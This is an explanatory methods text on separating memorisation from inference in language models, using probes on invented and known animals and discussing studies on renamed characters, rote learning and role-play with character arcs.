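The new names changed human accuracy by at most 2.2 points in a small check, so they did not make the questions much harder for people. Jiang and Ferraro attribute the models' losses to verbatim memory, but a new name also keeps a model from using gist memory. A model that has learned that Sheldon is a pedantic physicist can match a pedantic line to him without having memorised the line. Once Sheldon is renamed Jie Zhang, the model can use neither kind of memory unless it recognises the scene. The researchers gave the models short character descriptions to make up for this, but a few lines may contain much less than a model has learned about a famous character.

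The losses are therefore better evidence of recall in general than of verbatim recall. They also varied greatly between tasks. Guessing the speaker depends heavily on knowing the characters, while the answer to a question about a dialogue is often in the text. A gap measured for one property of an animal is weak evidence about the gap for another.

### The same shape at a lower level

Suppose the novel curve rises and falls with the known one but is lower throughout. The model can apparently infer danger, but something makes its readings more accurate for known animals. Recall of danger is only one candidate:

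| Possible reason for the gap | Further test |
|---|---|
| The model recalls that the known animal is dangerous or harmless | Exchange descriptions between known animals. The extra part of the reading should follow the name. |
| The model is less certain about novel animals | Give both sets longer descriptions. The gap should shrink. |
| A familiarity signal disrupts the reading of the sentence | Measure a property that no name could supply. The novel curve should be lower for that too. |
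| The novel names consist of rare tokens | Compare novel names that split into two tokens with those that split into five. Accuracy should fall as the number rises. |
| The known name supplies other useful facts | Add those facts to the novel animal's description. The gap should close. |

Uncertainty can produce a gap between known and novel items even when the model makes the right inference. Suppose people rate three animals at 2, 5 and 8. For known animals, the probe's average readings are also 2, 5 and 8, with a random error of 1.5 points. For novel animals, the model stays closer to the middle of the scale, so the averages are 3.5, 5 and 6.5, with the same random error. Both sets of averages are in the right order, but the expected correlation with the ratings falls from 0.85 to 0.63 because, on a plot of readings against ratings, the line for novel animals is half as steep while the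 points scatter around it by the same amount.

A flatter line for novel animals could also mean that their readings lack the part that comes from recall. Swapping the descriptions of known animals, as in the conflict condition, helps to distinguish these explanations.

To test for a general effect of unfamiliarity, the researcher needs a property that the model cannot have stored. She might add "that a child saw" to half the descriptions and "that a soldier saw" to the other half, then train a probe to tell which witness saw the animal. Stored facts about hippopotamuses don't help with this task. If the probe also does worse on the novel animals here, the cause must be something broader than recall of danger, such as a familiarity signal or an awkward name. Comparing short and long novel names then helps to identify the effect of tokens, because none of those animals appeared in the model's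 training data.

The name can also give the model information that the description leaves out. Given the name "hippopotamus", the model may retrieve the animal's weight, tusks and habit of defending territory. It could infer danger from these facts even if no text in its training data called hippopotamuses dangerous. The drellin's description contains none of these facts. Adding them would make the comparison fair, provided the model doesn't then recognise the drellin as a hippopotamus.

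### A different shape

Curves with different shapes may mean that the model recalls danger in some layers and infers it in others. The curve for known names with empty descriptions is the best place to look. In this invented example, each number is the correlation between the probe's readings and the human ratings:

| Layer | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known name alone | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
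| Novel name with description | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Known name with description | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Up to layer 4, the curve for described known animals matches the curve for their names alone. From layer 8, it is higher than both other curves. The simplest interpretation is that recall produces the early rise and the description adds information later.

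If known names by themselves gave readings near zero at layer 4, recall of danger could not easily explain the early rise. Invented names might delay the model's processing of the whole sentence, in which case the curve for whether a child or a soldier saw the animal should also rise late for novel animals. A familiarity signal could also lower the curve for novel animals, but only in the layers where that signal is strong, and those layers differ between models.

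### No signal for novel animals

A novel curve near zero is what recall predicts, but the researcher could get the same curve from a model that does infer danger. Before she concludes that it doesn't, she should check several things:

1. The probe may rely on recalled danger. She should check the result with one trained only on invented animals.
2. The invented name may disrupt the sentence. She can replace "the drellin" with "the creature" and keep the description.
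3. The model may work out danger only when it needs to. She can add a question about whether the animal is dangerous and measure at the last token before the answer.
4. She may have too few animals to rule out a useful signal.

If the model answers the question correctly but the probe finds nothing, the model must have inferred the danger and represented it in a form that the probe does not detect. If the model answers incorrectly and the probe finds nothing, even with a common word in place of the name, the case for recall is much stronger. That conclusion applies only to this model, this property and descriptions of this kind, because a model that cannot infer danger from one short sentence might do so from a paragraph.

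### When recall and learned structure work together

An answer can depend on both memory and a general rule, because rules often work on recalled facts. Someone who remembers that Ana is Ben's mother and knows what "mother" means can say that Ben is Ana's child. One could therefore reasonably object that the discussion so far seems to assume that a model either recalls something or has learned a general rule.

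In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), Wu, Das and colleagues produced this combination experimentally. They invented 100 pairs for each of five relations, such as a book and its author or a person and their mother. They first trained a model repeatedly on the pairs with a meaningless token between them, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then trained it on 50 of the pairs from each relation with a meaningful prompt, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

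One pass through the second phase, with a single wording per relation, raised the model's average accuracy on differently worded questions from 0.36 to 0.76. The model also learned to answer questions about the 50 pairs missing from that phase, and the probability it gave to their correct answers rose from 0.18 to 0.79 when the questions used the training wording. The improvement did not extend to unrelated questions. The team found similar gains in eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights.

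The model had memorised all 100 pairs before the second phase, so the remaining pairs, which Wu and colleagues describe as unseen, were unseen only in that phase. The model generalised the meaning of the token and used it to retrieve stored names. The experiment shows that a model can use memorised information flexibly, but not that rote learning produces knowledge of new items, because the model could not have named the mother of someone absent from its training data.

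Learned structure also comes from examples. A model can infer that the drellin is dangerous only because it has read about animals that charge, perhaps including hippopotamuses. Recall can help with one task and hurt with another, as Fascendini and colleagues found with their altered riddles. The researcher therefore shouldn't conclude that the model "understands" or "merely memorises". She should say which items and which information the result applies to:

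| Result | A conclusion she can defend | A conclusion that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The curves match | The model can infer danger from these descriptions without having met the animal | The model doesn't use memory for known animals |
| The novel curve is lower | The model can infer danger, but the readings are more accurate for known animals | The gap measures how much the model has memorised |
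| The shapes differ | Danger becomes readable at different layers for the two sets | Recall and inference happen in separate parts of the model |
| The novel curve stays near zero | This probe finds no sign that the model infers danger from these descriptions | The model has learned nothing general about danger |

### Measuring along a gradient of exposure

Comparing animals with several levels of exposure gives more information than comparing two groups. The researcher could use invented, obscure, moderately known and famous animals, with and without informative descriptions. If the model recalls how dangerous an animal is, the readings for names alone should become more accurate as exposure rises. If it can infer the danger just as well from a description, the readings for described animals should be accurate at every level of exposure.

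Before a researcher looks at a gradient like this, she has to work out what recall predicts. This is harder than it sounds, as Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *ARCANE*, a study of models that play characters from novels. A model should play Harry Potter differently in the first book and the fifth, because his values change. The researchers gave models an "arc", an outline of how a character had developed up to a particular chapter. Another language model scored how well the responses fitted that stage of the story. All six models did better with the arc than with any other kind of background information tested, such as chapter summaries.

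The novels were popular, so memorisation was a concern. Across the five main books, the gain from the arc was smallest for *Harry Potter*, at 3.0 points, and largest for *Anna Karenina*, at 5.6. This counts against the idea that the arc worked by triggering memories of the book, because the gain should then have been largest for *Harry Potter*, which probably has the most text online.

But a model that already remembers how Harry changes has less to learn from an outline of his arc, so memorisation could also explain why the gain was smallest for *Harry Potter*. Song and colleagues argue that if memorisation alone explained the results, the gain would shrink to zero or below for the most popular books, which it didn't. That prediction holds only if the models remembered the characters' development as well as the arc describes it. The smallest gain is therefore weak evidence against memorisation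 in general.

They also write that among the four older books, the less popular ones, as measured by downloads, tended to have larger gains. However, Benjamin Franklin's autobiography, which had the fewest downloads, was not one of the two books with the largest gains.

Results for two obscure novels, *He Knew He Was Right* and *The Odd Women*, fit the second account better:

| Model | Gain on the five main books | Gain on the two obscure novels |
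|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| ARCANE-8B | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| ARCANE-32B | 8.4 | 12.3 |

Without any background information, every model scored between 1.3 and 4.2 points lower on the obscure novels. In all six models, the gain from the arc was also slightly larger for supporting characters than for central ones. We would expect both patterns if memory partly replaces the arc, but the books also differ in other ways, and people had checked the arcs only for the five main books. Still, a gain on obscure novels shows that the arc helps even where the model remembers little, though memorisation may still affect the scores on *Harry Potter*.

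The same misreading is possible in the animal study. Adding a description may improve the readings less for the hippopotamus than for the drellin because the name "hippopotamus" already provides most of the information about danger. A small improvement for known animals would then be a sign of recall, not evidence against it.

### Training the model on the invented animals

Natural exposure is hard to separate from other differences, since famous animals also tend to be large and have short names. The researcher can avoid this problem by teaching the model about invented animals such as the drellin. She measures the model's representations of the invented animals, trains it on texts about a random subset of them, and then measures again. The animals' names, tokens and descriptions stay the same, so any difference that appears between the trained and untrained animals should come from the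 training.

Three groups would separate familiarity from recall of danger:

| Texts in the additional training | Makes the animal familiar | Stores how dangerous it is |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Facts unrelated to danger, such as who discovered it | Yes | No |
| The same facts, plus how dangerous it is | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the curve's average height after training is 0.45, 0.52 and 0.68 for the three groups, and 0.70 for real known animals (invented figures). Familiarity would account for 0.07 of the original gap of 0.25, and recall of danger for another 0.16. She should repeat the training with three copies of the model, rotating the animals so that each appears once in every group.

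Wu and colleagues implanted facts this way and followed the effect in the hidden states. At several points in training, they recorded the hidden state at the end of inputs such as "Gene Finley [X]". They measured how similar these hidden states were for pairs with the same relation, then subtracted the similarity for pairs with different relations. This difference rose from 0.058 before training to 0.191 after 20 passes through the memorised pairs, and to 0.258 after the second phase. Each relation had its own meaningless token, so some of the early increase may reflect the model learning to tell the tokens apart.

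They also varied how thoroughly a model memorised the pairs, which gives an experimental gradient of exposure. These are the results for 100 invented books and authors:

| Passes through the pairs | Accuracy with the meaningless token | Later accuracy with new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Between 6 and 10 passes, accuracy with the meaningless token could not improve, but later accuracy with new wordings still improved. So even if the model passes a quiz on every known animal, it may have learned about some of them better than others.

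Implanted facts may not be available in the sentence that the researcher uses. After the first phase, the model gave the right name a high probability only after the exact meaningless token, and a probability close to zero after a person's name alone. Recall can also fail when the question reverses the relation. When the team trained a model in the ordinary way on relations such as who someone's mother is, its accuracy on the reverse question was only 0.01, compared with 1 when the facts were in the prompt. Before measuring the curves, the researcher should check that the name "drellin" with an empty description now gives an accurate danger reading. If it doesn't, the model has not learned anything from the training that it can recall in that sentence.

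Training can also affect animals that she left out of it. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had a model memorise 100 pairs of mothers and children, then trained it to say that 50 of the mothers were abusing their children. The model also applied the accusation to the other 50 pairs, while still answering ordinary questions about them correctly. Similarly, if most of the animals in the additional training were dangerous, the model might treat every invented animal as dangerous. She needs equal numbers of dangerous and harmless animals in the training, and should check whether the model's treatment of the animals she left out has changed.

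A short burst of additional training also differs from seeing an animal mentioned occasionally during the original training. Oh and colleagues expect each of their additional training steps to have at least as much effect as seeing the same text during the original training, because the exposure is recent and repeated. The recall effect in such an experiment is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of the effect for real animals.

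### Changing the hidden states

The researcher can also change the hidden states directly and see whether the gap closes. To test a familiarity signal, she first finds its direction u, scaled to a length of 1. The sum u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + …, written u·h, gives an animal's position along that direction. If m is the average position of the known animals, she can move a novel animal there by replacing its hidden state h with

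h + (m − u·h) × u

Suppose the drellin's position along the familiarity direction is −1.2 and the average for known animals is 0.8. Moving the drellin to that average adds 2.0 times the direction. If each unit contributes 0.75 to the danger reading, the reading at that layer rises by 1.5 whether or not the model uses the signal. The researcher therefore has to make the change at an early layer and measure its effects on later ones. If later readings become more accurate for novel animals, the familiarity signal was causing at least part of the gap. Adding a random direction of the same length shows how much any disturbance of that size would change the later readings.

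Failing to close the gap is less conclusive than closing it, because later layers can rebuild a signal after it is removed, as Rupa and Andy found. A researcher should therefore also try the change at several layers at once.

To test recall, she can copy the hidden states for a known name into the sentence about the drellin, at the same layer and in the same positions. Both names need the same number of tokens. Copying from "hippopotamus" alone would make the drellin familiar as well as dangerous, so she also needs to copy from a familiar, harmless animal of similar size, such as a manatee.

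| Hidden states at the name come from | Danger reading at the end of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Drellin | 5.0 |
| Manatee | 5.4 |
| Hippopotamus | 7.1 |

In this invented example, the two known animals are about equally familiar, so familiarity can't easily explain the difference of 1.7 between them. The model must be carrying information about the hippopotamus from its name to the end of the sentence. That information could be danger itself or another fact about the animal, such as its tusks, from which later layers infer danger. Repeating the copy at each layer shows when the information reaches the last token, because after that point changing the name's hidden states no longer affects the reading.
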